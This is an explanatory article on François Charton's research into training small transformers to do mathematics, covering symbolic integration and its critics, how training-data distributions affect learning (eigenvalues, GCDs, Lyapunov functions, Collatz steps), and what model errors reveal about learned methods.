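# François Charton on whether AI can reason mathematically

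## The claim that mathematics can be learned from examples

François Charton is a French researcher who trains small neural networks to do mathematics. He argues that a network given enough problems paired with their solutions can learn to solve new problems of the same kind, without anyone programming mathematical rules into it. "Symbolic mathematics can be learned from examples only", he wrote in *Problem solving as a translation task*, the slides for a talk at the physics laboratory CERN in January 2024.

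The claim met resistance early. Mathematics requires exact answers, and neural networks were known for approximate ones. Also, in the first big demonstration, a network that computed integrals, the same programs generated both the training and the test problems. Critics could therefore ask whether the network had learned integration or only regularities in those programs' output.

Charton graduated from École Polytechnique in 1987 and from ENSAE, the French national school of statistics, in 1990. He then worked in media, advertising and software. In 2019 he joined Meta's research laboratory FAIR, with a second affiliation at École des Ponts, and in 2025 he moved to Axiom Math, a startup that builds AI to prove theorems. VnExpress' *Who is Carina Hong*, a profile of Axiom's founder, lists him among the company's key hires.

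In *L'intelligence artificielle peut-elle modéliser le langage mathématique?*, a seminar at the Collège de France on 6 January 2023, Charton gave reasons for both hope and doubt. The reasons for hope were that mathematics is a language, examples are easy to produce, and the same kind of network had already worked well on text, images and speech. The reasons for doubt were that neural networks fail at problems as simple as multiplication, and that "nous n'apprenons pas les mathématiques par l'exemple" (we do not learn mathematics by example).

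That last doubt does not refute the claim, since a machine need not learn the way people do. Language models learn to translate French without a grammar book or a dictionary, unlike most adults who learn French. But the doubt does suggest where the claim might fail. A student who knows the rule that the integral of a constant k is kx can apply it to any k. A network that has only seen examples may not have learned the rule, and a high score on similar examples does not show whether it has.

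### Problem solving as translation

Charton's networks are transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer reads and writes sequences of tokens, each of them a digit, a symbol or a piece of a word. The design was introduced in 2017 for translation, and Charton's version keeps its two halves, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns the input tokens into vectors (lists of numbers) and passes them through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention mixes information between positions, so that each token's vector comes to depend on the tokens around it. The decoder then writes the output one token at a time, using the encoder's vectors and the output so far.

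In his June 2025 lecture *AI for maths and maths for AI*, Charton illustrated this with a French phrase about the Mirabeau bridge. Once the decoder has written "under the", the next English word has to be "Mirabeau", but the third French word means "bridge", so word-by-word substitution would fail.

Three kinds of transformer come up in the debate over Charton's claims. A specialist model is a small transformer trained from scratch on pairs of problems and solutions for one mathematical task. A large language model (LLM) is much bigger and is trained first on text (about 500 billion words for ChatGPT, according to the 2023 slides), then adapted to many tasks. A reasoning model is an LLM trained further, largely by rewarding correct answers, to work through long intermediate steps before it answers. *A Survey on the Use of Machine Learning within Computer Algebra* (Shafiq, England and Zaidi,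 2026) distinguishes LLMs, which write out steps, from models like Charton's, which go directly from problem to answer. Nearly all of Charton's own evidence concerns specialist models, and applying it to the other two kinds requires further argument.

The recipe starts with notation. Take 2 + 3 × (5 + 2). As a tree, it has the first plus sign at the root, with two branches: the number 2, and a multiplication sign. The multiplication sign has the branches 3 and a second plus sign, and under that plus sign sit 5 and 2. Now write down each node before its branches, going from left to right:

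+ 2 × 3 + 5 2

The expression keeps its meaning without brackets, because every operator applies to the two complete expressions that follow it. Functions, equations and derivatives are written the same way.

Next comes the data: a program generates millions of problems with their solutions, both written as token sequences. Training then adjusts the network so that it gives high probability to the correct solution. For a problem x and a solution with tokens y₁, y₂, …, y_T, that probability is a product of next-token predictions:

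p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | y₁, x) · … · p(y_T | y₁, …, y_{T−1}, x)

Nothing in the formula refers to mathematics. It would work equally well for French and English, and Charton makes the same point in his slides: "the model knows no maths".

The researchers use mathematics again at the end, when they test the network on problems it has not seen. A correct answer counts even if its tokens differ from those of the reference solution. For an integral, ordinary algebra software differentiates the network's answer and compares the result with the original function.

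### Integration in 2019

In *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics* (2019), Guillaume Lample and Charton, both then at Facebook, applied the recipe to integrals and differential equations, two staples of university calculus. Integration, unlike differentiation, is not mechanical. The full description of the Risch algorithm, the basis of modern integration software, is more than 100 pages long. Lample and Charton suspected that much of the skill of integrating lay in recognizing patterns.

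They produced training pairs in three ways. In forward generation, a program writes a random function and asks the algebra package SymPy to integrate it, and throws the function away if SymPy fails. This yields only problems that existing software can already solve. Backward generation chooses the solution first. The program writes a random function F, differentiates it to get f, and stores f as the problem and F as its answer. This is fast and always works, but it rarely produces simple problems with long answers, such as x³ sin(x). The third method fills part of that gap with integration by parts. For two random functions F and G with derivatives f and g,

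∫ F·g = F·G − ∫ f·G

so whenever the integral of f·G is already in the collection, the integral of F·g comes free. Altogether this gave 80 million pairs, in one variable, with up to 15 operators and whole numbers from −5 to 5 as the starting constants.

A six-layer transformer trained on such data did very well on 5,000 held-out problems from the same generator. Its first answer was right 93.6% of the time for forward data, 98.4% for backward data and 96.8% for integration by parts. When the network proposed 50 candidates and a problem counted as solved if any of them was correct, the figures rose to between 96.2% and 99.7%. Second-order differential equations were much harder, at 43.0% with one candidate and 81.2% with 50.

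The comparison with commercial software drew attention. On 500 backward-generated integrals, the network's first answer was right 98.4% of the time. Mathematica, with 30 seconds per problem, solved 84.0%, Maple 67.4% and Matlab 65.2%. Facebook AI's announcement, *Using neural networks to solve advanced mathematics equations* (2020), credited the system with "symbolic reasoning". Charton was more modest in Quanta Magazine's *Symbolic Mathematics Finally Yields to Neural Networks* (2020), calling integration one of the most "pattern recognition-like problems in math", though he also said that "if you can do integration, you should be able to do proving".

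Lample and Charton also tested each network on problems from the other generators. The results are less flattering and probably the most important in the paper. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with fifty candidates.

| Training data | Forward test | Backward test | By-parts test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 96.2 | 17.2 | 88.9 |
| Backward | 27.5 | 99.7 | 59.2 |
| Backward and by parts | 56.1 | 99.7 | 99.5 |
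| All three | 94.3 | 99.7 | 99.7 |

A network that solves 99.7% of one set of integrals and 27.5% of another has not learned integration in the sense a mathematician would mean. The paper attributes the gap to backward data containing long problems with short answers (70 tokens against 21, on average), which teaches the network that integrating tends to shorten an expression. Forward data contains short problems with long answers. Still, the network trained on forward data did not simply copy SymPy. Its training data contained only integrals SymPy could solve, yet it sometimes solved integrals SymPy could not.

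### What the critics found

Within weeks, the New York University computer scientist Ernest Davis published a review, *The Use of Deep Learning for Symbolic Integration* (2019). He called the work impressive but the claim to outperform Mathematica "very much overstated". Every integral in that comparison came from backward generation, so the network had beaten Mathematica on enormous expressions that happen to have a short, neat integral, a class that Mathematica's makers had little reason to care about.

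A later experiment supports Davis on how much the test set matters. *Symbolic integration by integrating learning models with different strengths and weaknesses* (2021) combined eight trained networks and reached 99.79% on its own test problems. Mathematica scored 98.30% on the same problems, still below the networks but well above its 84.0% in the 2019 comparison.

Davis also pointed to problems that the generators would almost never produce. The function sin²(e^(e^x)) + cos²(e^(e^x)) looks complicated but equals 1, so its integral is x. Charton told Davis that the system did no simplifying at that stage and could not have solved such problems. Davis thought this would be easy to fix. He criticized the comparison for differential equations more strongly. Mathematica searches among special functions, such as Bessel functions, while the network considered only elementary ones, and the testers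 had made sure that an elementary solution existed. Roger Germundsson, head of research at Mathematica's maker Wolfram, made a similar complaint to Quanta Magazine about the "thin slice" of expressions tested. The Facebook group replied that very simple modifications would let future versions handle the missing functions.

Most complicated functions have no elementary integral. Given one of these, Mathematica finds no answer or runs out of time, whereas the network always returns something, which is then wrong. Wrong answers can be caught by differentiating them and then discarded, and Lample and Charton did check answers this way. But both the check and the training data depend on software for simplifying expressions, which specialists in symbolic mathematics spent decades building. Davis said the network was "like the worst possible student in a calculus class", one with no grasp of concepts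 or rules who had looked at 80 million examples and got a feeling for what integrals look like. The comparison is unkind but fairly close to Charton's own account of the method, though he and Davis disagree about how much such a feeling is worth.

Davis ran no experiments, but others did. In a 2020 update to *Can Neural Networks Learn Symbolic Rewriting?* (2019), Piotrowski, Urban and colleagues measured how many of the integration test problems also occur in the training data, ignoring the values and signs of the constants. The overlap was about 75% for integration by parts, 65% for forward data and 25% for backward data. The high scores on the first two sets therefore look less impressive. The Mathematica comparison is least affected because it used backward data.

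In *Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models*, Welleck, West and colleagues (2021) found that the network often got the numbers wrong in very simple integrals, which counts against the idea that it had memorized templates and merely filled in the numbers. They tested the released network, trained on all three kinds of data, on functions with coefficients up to 100, a range its training data covered. It integrated 30 cos(39x) correctly, but for 17 cos(83x) it answered sin(83x)/17, when the right coefficient is 17/83. Over 1,000 pairs of coefficients, its first answer was wrong for 28% of such cosines and 30% of exponentials. It made no mistakes on logarithms, where the coefficients only need to be copied into place, so the trouble seems to lie in division.

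The network did worse on sums. It could integrate x²⁰⁹ and x⁷⁶⁴ separately but not x²⁰⁹ + x⁷⁶⁴, although the integral of a sum is the sum of the integrals. When it had integrated two powers correctly on their own, it still got their sum wrong 85% of the time. It also failed more often on longer problems, where the share of wrong first answers rose from 1.6% at the lengths used in training to 59% at 35 operators. It even failed to integrate some constants. Asked to integrate −136, it gave an expression that simplifies to −128x.

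Searching more thoroughly through the network's candidates helps only partly. On the simple functions, checking 500 candidates instead of one removed most of the failures with exponentials. But the network typically gave its wrong first answer a probability above 0.9 and the correct answer, further down the list, a probability near zero. Welleck and colleagues conclude that the failures come mainly from what the network learned.

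These results refute the strongest reading of Charton's claim, that the 2019 network had acquired the rules of integration. They are consistent with a weaker reading, that a network can learn from examples alone to solve the great majority of hard problems that resemble its training data. That is often not enough for users of algebra software, because they pay for guaranteed answers. Shafiq and colleagues found few studies that replace symbolic algorithms with a network, and many more that use machine learning to guide those algorithms. *AlphaIntegrator* (2024), for instance, uses a transformer to choose the next step in an integration, and took about half as many search steps as SymPy on the problems it solved.

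Charton has since conceded much of the point about unfamiliar problems. In his 2023 seminar, he said that the model no longer generalizes when test data come from a different distribution, then added that it can if the test problems do not differ too much. His 2024 slides call this problem "distribution woes". In their summary, he now describes "comparable performance" with Mathematica on familiar problems, though on an earlier slide in the same talk he still describes the network as outperforming the best algebra systems. Welleck and colleagues suspected that a solution would have to come from the training data, the architecture or the learning algorithm, and Charton began working on the data.

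## How the choice of training data changes what a model learns

Charton's remedy for poor results on unfamiliar problems is to change the training data, not the model. He claims that, for a fixed task and transformer, accuracy and learning speed depend on the training distribution, which is how often each kind of problem and solution appears in the examples a model learns from. The training distribution also affects out-of-distribution generalization, which is accuracy on problems drawn from a different distribution than the training data. In the abstract of *Mathematics as a Translation Task* (2024), a talk at the French research institute IHES, Charton wrote that the choice of training distribution "can make a large difference in model performance".

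The best training data need not resemble the test problems. In several of Charton's experiments, a model did better on ordinary problems after training on unusual ones.

### Eigenvalues

An eigenvalue of a matrix M is a number λ for which some nonzero vector v satisfies Mv = λv. A symmetric 5 × 5 matrix has five of them. The default way to make a random symmetric matrix is to draw all its entries independently from one distribution, which gives a Wigner matrix. The eigenvalues of large Wigner matrices follow a semicircle law, so they spread symmetrically around zero within a fixed range.

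In *Linear algebra with transformers* (2021), Charton trained transformers on Wigner matrices, and they scored nearly perfectly on new matrices of the same kind. But accuracy fell to 26% when the entries of the test matrices were 10% more spread out than in training, and to 2% when they were 30% more spread out. The models failed on all matrices with only positive eigenvalues.

Charton then changed the eigenvalues in the training data. Any symmetric matrix can be written as HDHᵀ, where D holds the eigenvalues and H their directions. He factored Wigner matrices this way, replaced the eigenvalues in D with numbers from another distribution, and multiplied the factors back together. *What is my math transformer doing?* (2022) compares seven such distributions, and the table gives the percentage of 5 × 5 problems solved for some of them. The Gaussian distribution is the bell curve, and the Laplace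 distribution has a sharper peak and produces extreme values more often.

| Training eigenvalues | Wigner test | Uniform test | Laplace test | Positive test (semicircle, absolute values) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wigner | 100 | 34 | 39 | 1 |
| Uniform | 93 | 100 | 70 | 92 |
| Gaussian | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Laplace | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Positive only (Laplace, absolute values) | 0 | 4 | 5 | 100 |

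The Gaussian and Laplace models solved Wigner matrices, but the Wigner model mostly failed on Gaussian and Laplace matrices. The Gaussian model needed 2.4 million examples to reach 99% accuracy on Wigner matrices and the Laplace model needed 2.7 million, while the Wigner model needed 3.6 million. The gap was wider for 8 × 8 matrices, where the Gaussian and Laplace models reached 99% within 13.2 million examples and the best Wigner model was still at 0.5% after 36 million.

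Charton concluded that these results refute the idea that transformers "merely interpolate" from memorized examples. His argument is that the Laplace model solved 97% to 100% of the positive matrices, even though they were rare in its training data. If each of eight eigenvalues is equally likely to be positive or negative, all eight are positive with probability 1/2⁸, or about 0.4%.

The experiment is good evidence against interpolation in the sense of looking up nearby examples and averaging their answers. About 140,000 of the 36 million examples (0.4%) were positive matrices, but an 8 × 8 symmetric matrix has 36 independent entries, and 140,000 points are very sparse in 36 dimensions. A model that only averaged nearby answers would do badly. The experiment is weaker evidence against the view that a model can handle only the range its data covers. Gaussian and Laplace eigenvalues cover the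 range of the other test sets, and models trained without negative eigenvalues failed on matrices that had them.

Charton tested whether the robust distributions work because they contain more hard cases. For matrix inversion, these are matrices whose largest eigenvalue is many times their smallest in absolute value. Uniformly distributed eigenvalues produce the fewest hard cases, but models trained on them generalized about as well as the others, so the explanation failed. The 2022 statement covers only specialist models, and Charton later said that LLMs do interpolate.

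### The greatest common divisor

The greatest common divisor (GCD) of two whole numbers is the largest number that divides both, so the GCD of 16 and 24 is 8. Euclid's algorithm finds it by repeated division with remainder. In his January 2023 seminar, Charton described small transformers trained on random pairs of numbers up to one million, written as digits in a chosen base. In base 30, a model reached 85% accuracy after 300,000 examples and 95% after 45 million. In base 31, accuracy stayed at 61%. The GCD of two numbers is the same in every base, so the gap suggests the base-30 model had learned something other than how to compute GCDs.

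The 61% is easy to explain. Let p be the probability that two random numbers have GCD 1. For their GCD to be k, both must be multiples of k, which has probability 1/k². After dividing both by k, the results must also have GCD 1, which has probability p. Therefore

P(GCD = k) = p / k²

These probabilities add up to 1, and 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, so p = 6/π² ≈ 0.608. A model that always answers 1 is therefore right 60.8% of the time. The base-31 model did only slightly better. It also got GCD 31 right, because multiples of 31 end in 0 in base 31, but only about 0.06% of pairs have that GCD.

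In base 2, a number ending in n zeros is divisible by 2ⁿ. The base-2 model in effect counted the zeros at the end of each number and raised 2 to the smaller count. For 60 (111100) and 56 (111000) this gives 4, the correct GCD. For 28 (11100) and 14 (1110) it gives 2, but the GCD is 14.

The same shortcut works in base 30, with more primes. Since 30 = 2 × 3 × 5, the last digits of a number show whether small powers of 2, 3 and 5 divide it. After long training, the model gave correct answers when the GCD was a product of one number from each of {1, 2, 4, 8}, {1, 3, 9, 27} and {1, 5, 25}. Only 27 of the numbers up to 100 have this form, but the frequencies of all such products add up to 94.6%, almost exactly the accuracy Charton measured. The model could therefore score 95% while getting most GCD values wrong. Charton said in the seminar that "les mathématiques sous-jacentes ne sont pas apprises"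 (the underlying mathematics is not learned).

Model size made almost no difference. *Learning the greatest common divisor* (2023), which Charton presented at ICLR in 2024, reports 93.3% accuracy in base 30 for a network with under 300,000 parameters and 93.4% for one with 714 million. In base 31, models of every size scored 61%. The paper also introduces a better measure, the number of GCDs from 1 to 100 that a model gets right, using about 1,000 test pairs for each.

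One of Charton's two changes to the training data was to make small numbers more common. When numbers up to one million are all equally likely, 90% of them exceed 100,000, and the model almost never sees a pair like 6 and 9. Charton instead drew the two input numbers log-uniformly, so that one-digit numbers were as common as six-digit ones. Both numbers were then below 100 in 11% of examples. In his slides for *AI from generated data*, he compares this to school, where children master easy cases first and sometimes learn them by rote. The mix stays the same throughout training, unlike a school curriculum, so the model has no chance to forget the easy cases.

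Charton's second change was to the distribution of outcomes. Large GCDs are rare because the frequency of a GCD of k falls as 1/k², and he made it fall as 1/k instead. The table shows how many GCDs out of 100 the best of several models learned. The models in the two right-hand columns were trained on about 300 million examples.

| Base | Uniform operands | Log-uniform operands | Log-uniform operands and outcomes |
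|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 25 | 17 |
| 10 | 13 | 48 | 65 |
| 30 | 27 | 56 | 72 |
| 31 | 2 | 44 | 64 |
| 420 | 38 | 59 | 88 |
| 1000 | 14 | 71 | 91 |

With log-uniform operands alone, the best result in any base was 73 of the 100 GCDs tested. With both changes it was 91, and the nine missing GCDs were the primes from 59 to 97. The test did not change, so the gains come from the training data. They are slightly inflated, though, because the second change draws GCDs only from 1 to 100, the range in which the test counts successes.

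Going further and making all GCDs from 1 to 100 equally common hurt performance. A base-10 model trained this way still sorted pairs into sensible groups, but nothing in the training data favored one answer over another within a group. At one point in training it answered 1 for pairs with GCD 1, 3 or 7, and shortly after it answered 73 for the same pairs. Its accuracy on random pairs fell from 81% to 6% in a single epoch of 300,000 examples. A base-1000 model eventually learned 95 GCDs, but it got only 43% of pairs with GCD 1 right, and most random pairs have GCD 1. The base-2 model in the table had a similar problem with log-uniform outcomes. It never learned GCD 1, and its accuracy on random pairs was 16.5%.

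With better training data, the 2024 models learned much more of the mathematics than the 2023 models had. They recognized more primes, but they did not learn Euclid's algorithm or any other general rule. Charton describes their method as a sieve, in which the model learns to recognize one prime after another as a common divisor, and each new prime splits its existing groups of pairs. If a pair's only common factor is a prime the model has not yet learned, it answers 1.

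### Repeated examples

A training mix also determines how often the model sees the same example. Developers of language models usually avoid repetition because they believe that fresh data is better and that memorizing hurts generalization. Charton and Kempe (2024), in *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, tested this by fixing the total number of examples a model sees and varying how many of them are distinct.

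Models trained to compute greatest common divisors (GCDs) in base 1000 learned more when examples were repeated, unless there were too few distinct examples. With about one billion training examples in total, models that saw no repeats, apart from rare chance duplicates, learned 27 GCDs on average. Models with 100 million distinct examples learned 37, and those with 25 million, each seen about 42 times, learned 62. Models with one million distinct examples began to overfit and stopped at 21.

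Models learned multiplication modulo 67 (multiply two numbers, divide by 67 and keep the remainder) only when training examples were repeated. After 600 million examples, none of the 30 models trained on fresh data had learned the task. Of 25 models trained 12 times on each of 50 million examples, seven reached 99% accuracy and 22 reached at least 50%. Repetition also let four-layer transformers compute the eigenvalues of 10 × 10 matrices, which had previously required eight layers, though only four of 30 models succeeded.

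Charton and Kempe then tried repeating a small part of the data far more often than the rest. They picked 50,000 examples at random from a set of 100 million GCD examples and drew a quarter of the training examples from those 50,000. Each of the 50,000 appeared about 3,000 times in training, and each of the others four or five times. The model learned 69 GCDs, compared with 27 for ordinary training on the same data with the same total number of training examples. Choosing the repeated examples deliberately, for instance by favoring small numbers or large GCDs, brought little or no further improvement.

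This last result complicates Charton's claim. A random subset has the same mix of problems as the whole, so the benefit came from the repetition itself and had little to do with the kinds of problem repeated. Charton and Kempe do not know how the network benefits from an example that recurs only once in 200,000. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025), by another group, gives some support for the benefit of repetition from a different task, in which a transformer must recall which items it has seen paired together. Repetition sped up learning there too, as the group's theory predicted. It is less clear whether repetition would help LLMs. Charton and Kempe suggest it for fine-tuning, but they also cite a 2022 study by Hernandez and colleagues in which repeating a subset of the data harmed language models.

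### Lyapunov functions

On GCDs and eigenvalues, ordinary software can supply as many correct answers as anyone wants. Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024), in *Global Lyapunov functions*, took on a problem for which no general method exists. Consider a system of quantities x that change over time according to ẋ = f(x), with an equilibrium at 0. The system is stable if it stays close to 0 whenever it starts close enough to 0. In 1892 the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov showed that this is guaranteed if someone can find a function V with these properties:

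V(0) = 0, V(x) > 0 for every other x, V(x) → ∞ as x moves far away, and ∇V(x) · f(x) ≤ 0

V is like the height of a ball in a bowl. The last expression is the rate at which V changes as the system moves, so the condition means that the ball never rolls uphill. For ẋ₁ = −x₁ and ẋ₂ = −x₂, the function V = x₁² + x₂² works, because its rate of change is −2x₁² − 2x₂², which is never positive. For most systems, nobody knows how to find V or whether one exists. Algorithms can find V for some small polynomial systems if V is a sum of squares.

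Forward generation would therefore have produced only systems of that kind, so the team worked backward, building each system around a random V. Setting f = −∇V would satisfy the last condition, but finding V would then only require integrating f, which is a different and simpler problem. Alfarano and colleagues instead multiplied each component of −∇V by a random squared function and added a random vector field w at right angles to ∇V. The condition still holds because w · ∇V = 0.

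The danger is that the way a problem is written can reveal its solution. Charton's slides for *Discovering global Lyapunov functions* illustrate this with polynomial roots. A model can read the roots off (x − 2)(x − 5)(x − 7), but it has to work them out from x³ − 14x² + 59x − 70. The team simplified its systems to hide such traces, though Charton says there is no guarantee that none remain. The best check is to test the model on problems generated in a different way.

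A model trained on one million backward-generated polynomial systems solved 99% of new ones on its first try. With 50 candidate answers per problem, it also solved 73% of forward-generated systems with a known Lyapunov function, which suggests it had not merely learned to undo the generator. It solved 35% of a related forward-generated set where V only has to be a barrier function, which may be zero away from the equilibrium. When the researchers added 300 examples of the barrier problem, about 0.03% of the training data, accuracy rose from 35% to 89% on that problem and from 73% to 83% on the forward-generated Lyapunov problems.

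The enriched model solved 84% of 1,500 polynomial systems that SOSTOOLS, the standard sum-of-squares software, can solve. Three earlier AI tools solved 30% to 46%, but they were designed for a weaker kind of stability. The team also gave 75 of the problems to 25 first-year master's students in mathematics. Each student had 30 minutes for three problems, and together they solved seven (9.33%). This shows that the problems are hard for students, but it is weak evidence of how specialists with more time would do.

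Random systems that nobody had solved were a harder test. On polynomial systems with two or three equations, the model found valid Lyapunov functions for 11.8%, compared with 1.1% for the team's version of the SOSTOOLS method and 4.3% for the best AI competitor. A version trained on more varied data solved 12.7% of non-polynomial systems, for which no general algorithm exists. Most random systems are unstable and have no Lyapunov function, so 12% could be close to the highest possible score or far below it.

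These are new mathematical results, and software can check each proposed V. But Alfarano and colleagues write, "We do not claim that the Transformer is reasoning." They suggest "super-intuition" instead, and attribute the results to the choice of training examples rather than to any change in the transformer.

### When a better mix makes things worse

Making rare cases more common in the training data should help if they are hard because they are rare, and it did help for GCDs. Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, tried this on a calculation from the Collatz sequence, a famous source of hard questions in number theory. The calculation begins with a loop that runs k times, and each extra repetition halves the number of inputs that need it. Only about 6% of inputs have k of 5 or more, and models did badly on large k.

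The researchers made all values of k from 1 to 16 equally common in training, and in a second version made their frequency fall only as 1/k. They trained models in every base from 2 to 57 and tested them on the natural distribution. In odd bases, where ordinary training had given accuracies between 25% and 89%, no model exceeded 1.3% with either new mix. Models in even bases did better, but equal frequencies usually lowered their accuracy, in base 50 from 89.5% to 49.3%. The 1/k mix changed accuracy little in most even bases, with a few exceptions such as base 54, where it rose from 90.3% to 97.3%. Charton and Narayanan suspect that models in odd bases need the many easy cases of the natural distribution to start learning at all.

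Training data clearly matters, since changing it took some models from 89% to zero. But the results count against the hope of a general recipe for good data, because a researcher could not have predicted from what was known in advance that rebalancing the data helps with GCDs and ruins performance on the Collatz task.

The successes also relied on people who knew a lot about the problem. Charton knew how the eigenvalues of random matrices behave and that GCDs follow a 1/k² law, and Alfarano and colleagues had software that could solve 300 useful examples. The researchers gave the models no rules, but passed on some of this knowledge through their choice of examples. They could also compare training mixes on test problems with known answers, which an open problem may not have. In his Lyapunov slides, Charton asks what these "distributions of problems" really are and writes that "we need a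 theory of this."

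## What a model's errors show about what it has learned

People who ask whether AI can reason about mathematics may be asking one of four things. They may want to know whether a model gives right answers, or whether even its wrong answers have the properties that every solution must have. A stricter question is whether the model carries out an algorithm that works on any input. A mathematician may want a justified argument, such as a proof.

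Charton's experiments directly measure whether a model's answers are right. His studies of wrong answers test whether the model respects mathematical properties and, less directly, whether it has learned a general algorithm. He does not test whether a model can give a justified argument, because his specialist models output only an answer, without reasons.

### Errors that are roughly right

Diagonalizing a symmetric matrix M means factoring it as M = HDHᵀ, where D contains the eigenvalues and H the corresponding eigenvectors. In an exact solution, the rows of H have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and the same is true of the columns.

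Charton tested a model with 92% accuracy on 100,000 matrices, and it failed on about 8,000 of them. Its eigenvalues were within 1% of the correct values in all but six of the 100,000 cases, and the rows and columns of H had length 1 in 98.9% of cases. In almost all the failures, the rows and columns of H were not quite at right angles. Much weaker models showed the same pattern. On 6 × 6 matrices, a model with only 43% accuracy still got the eigenvalues right 99.6% of the time.

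A hallucination here means a wrong answer unrelated to the correct one. In his 2022 paper, Charton wrote that math transformers do not hallucinate "absurd solutions" but remain "roughly right". The eigenvalues are good evidence for this, since they differ from matrix to matrix and the model has to work them out from M. The row lengths are weaker evidence, because every H in the training data had rows of length 1, and a model could learn to produce such rows without learning much about diagonalization.

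Charton could also tell the model's failures from its successes by the condition number of H. A matrix's condition number is the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value, and it measures how unevenly the matrix stretches space. For a perfect H it is exactly 1. Classifying an answer as wrong if H had a condition number above 1.045, and as right otherwise, was correct in 99.3% of cases. This high accuracy is partly to be expected, because a condition number near 1 is close to what a correct answer requires. H is also part of the model's own answer, so the rule can only detect an error after the model has made it.

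For matrix inversion, Charton predicted 98% of the model's successes and failures from the problem alone, by checking whether the condition number of the input matrix exceeded 66. Matrices with high condition numbers are known to be hard to invert, so he concluded that the models "fail for good mathematical reasons". Neither result shows what method a model uses, let alone whether the method is general. The Collatz study came much closer to showing this.

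### The long Collatz step

A Collatz sequence starts from a positive whole number. If a number n in the sequence is even, the next one is n/2, and if n is odd, the next one is (3n + 1)/2. The Collatz conjecture is that every such sequence reaches 1. Charton and Narayanan trained transformers to predict the number several steps ahead in the sequence, but did not work on the conjecture itself.

Their "long Collatz step" starts from an odd number n. Apply n → (3n + 1)/2 until the result is even, and let k be the number of repetitions. Then halve until the result is odd, and let k′ be the number of halvings. From 27 this gives

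27 → 41 → 62 → 31

with k = 2 and k′ = 1. There is also a formula for the result, κ(n). Since (3n + 1)/2 + 1 = (3/2)(n + 1), each repetition of the first loop multiplies n + 1 by 3/2, and therefore

κ(n) = ((3/2)^k · (n + 1) − 1) / 2^k′

For 27, the formula gives (9/4 · 28 − 1)/2 = 62/2 = 31. The difficulty is that k and k′ depend on n. An ordinary program finds them with two loops, checking after each step whether to stop. The transformer has to write the answer without intermediate steps.

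Charton and Narayanan trained a model in each base on about 300 million random pairs of n and κ(n). The inputs were odd numbers up to 10¹². There are 500 billion of these, so each model was trained on no more than 0.06% of them. On 100,000 test cases, the base-24 model made 243 errors and the base-32 model made 265. Both were just over 99.7% accurate, though Charton's slides for *Transformers for Mathematical Discovery* list 99.8%. In most odd bases, accuracy stayed below 83%.

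Accuracy rose in jumps, and the levels were the same in every base. Each jump came when a model learned a new class of inputs, which Charton and Narayanan could identify by the last digits of n in binary. A model got over 95% of inputs right in the classes it had learned and less than 1% in the others.

| Accuracy | New binary endings | Their loop lengths (k, k′) | Some bases that stopped here |
|---|---|---|---|
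| 25% | 001 | (1, 1) | 3 |
| 37.5% | 1011 | (2, 1) | 11 |
| 56% | 1101, 00111 | (1, 2), (3, 1) | 5, 13, 19 |
| 72% | 00101, 10011, 101111 | (1, 3), (2, 2), (4, 1) | 7, 21, 27 |

The number 27 is 11011 in binary, so it belongs to the class of numbers ending in 1011. The number of 1s at the end is k, which is easy to see, but it is much less obvious that the ending also fixes k′. Charton and Narayanan noticed this from the models' behavior and then proved that the last k + k′ + 1 binary digits determine both loop lengths. Charton's later slides, *Mathematical Discovery*, mention a related 2006 theorem by Kontorovich and Sinai. A pair (k, k′) occurs with probability 1/2^(k+k′), which explains the accuracy levels. The pair (1, 1) accounts for a quarter of all inputs, and (2, 1) adds an eighth.

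The errors follow a pattern too. Suppose a model has learned some cases with a given k, but k′ is larger than any it has learned for that k. The model then answers as if k′ were the largest value it has learned. The base-27 model, for example, had learned k′ up to 3 for k = 1. The sequence from 53 is

53 → 80 → 40 → 20 → 10 → 5

with k = 1 and k′ = 4. By this rule, the model would stop one halving too early and answer 10. In most odd bases, about 70% of wrong answers were exactly 2, 4 or 8 times the right one. If k itself is too large, the model usually answers as if k were the largest value it has learned and k′ were 1. Charton's slides say that these two rules account for over 90% of errors in all bases.

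The rules do not fit the best models' errors, however. Miscounting a loop typically puts the answer off by a factor such as 2 or 2/3, but 93% of the base-24 model's wrong answers were within 3% of the correct value. It usually got the first and last digits right and some of the middle ones wrong. Errors in the odd bases are systematic but not close to the correct value, and an answer eight times too large is as useless to a user as a random guess.

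### Hidden knowledge or a list of cases

Charton concludes from these errors that a transformer "knows more about the problem than its decoded output" shows, as he writes in his later slides. The title of the paper, *Transformers know more than they can tell*, makes the same point, which he compares in the slides to the philosopher Michael Polanyi's idea of tacit knowledge. But he also concludes in the slides that the model learns "a series of special cases" instead of the full algorithm.

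There is good evidence that the models found real structure. A base-27 model sorted its inputs by their binary endings, although none of its data was in binary. This is hard in an odd base, where a number's remainder when divided by 8 depends on all of its digits. When Charton and Narayanan trained similar models just to convert numbers from one base to another, only eight of 108 reached 98% accuracy, and all eight converted between closely related bases such as 4 and 8. They write that it "remains a mystery" how the odd-base models sort their inputs.

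The base-24 model's results are also hard to explain if it learned only a list of cases. The model never gave an exact answer when k was 11 or more. About 98 of 100,000 random inputs have such a k, yet fewer than 20 of the model's errors were off by more than 3%. The model must therefore have come within 3% of the right answer for most of these inputs, which means it did roughly the right multiplication even for loop lengths it never got exactly right.

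However, the models did not learn to repeat a step until a condition holds. Charton and Narayanan trained another set of models on the first loop alone, and these still learned one value of k at a time. The best reached k = 9. Charton and Narayanan point out that ordinary software has limits too, such as handling only 64-bit integers. That comparison is generous to the transformers, because every number up to 10¹² fits into 40 binary digits, and the models failed on inputs well within the range they trained on.

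The two conclusions are partly compatible, because a model can respect the mathematical properties of a problem without using a general algorithm to solve it. The disagreement is over whether the network contains one formula that works for any loop length or a separate formula for each pair (k, k′). To help settle this, researchers could remove every number with k = 6 from the training data, keep those with k = 5 and k = 7, and then test the model on k = 6. A model with one general formula should get at least the size of the answers right, while a model with separate formulas should treat these inputs as if they had a different k. Charton and Narayanan's paper does not include this test.

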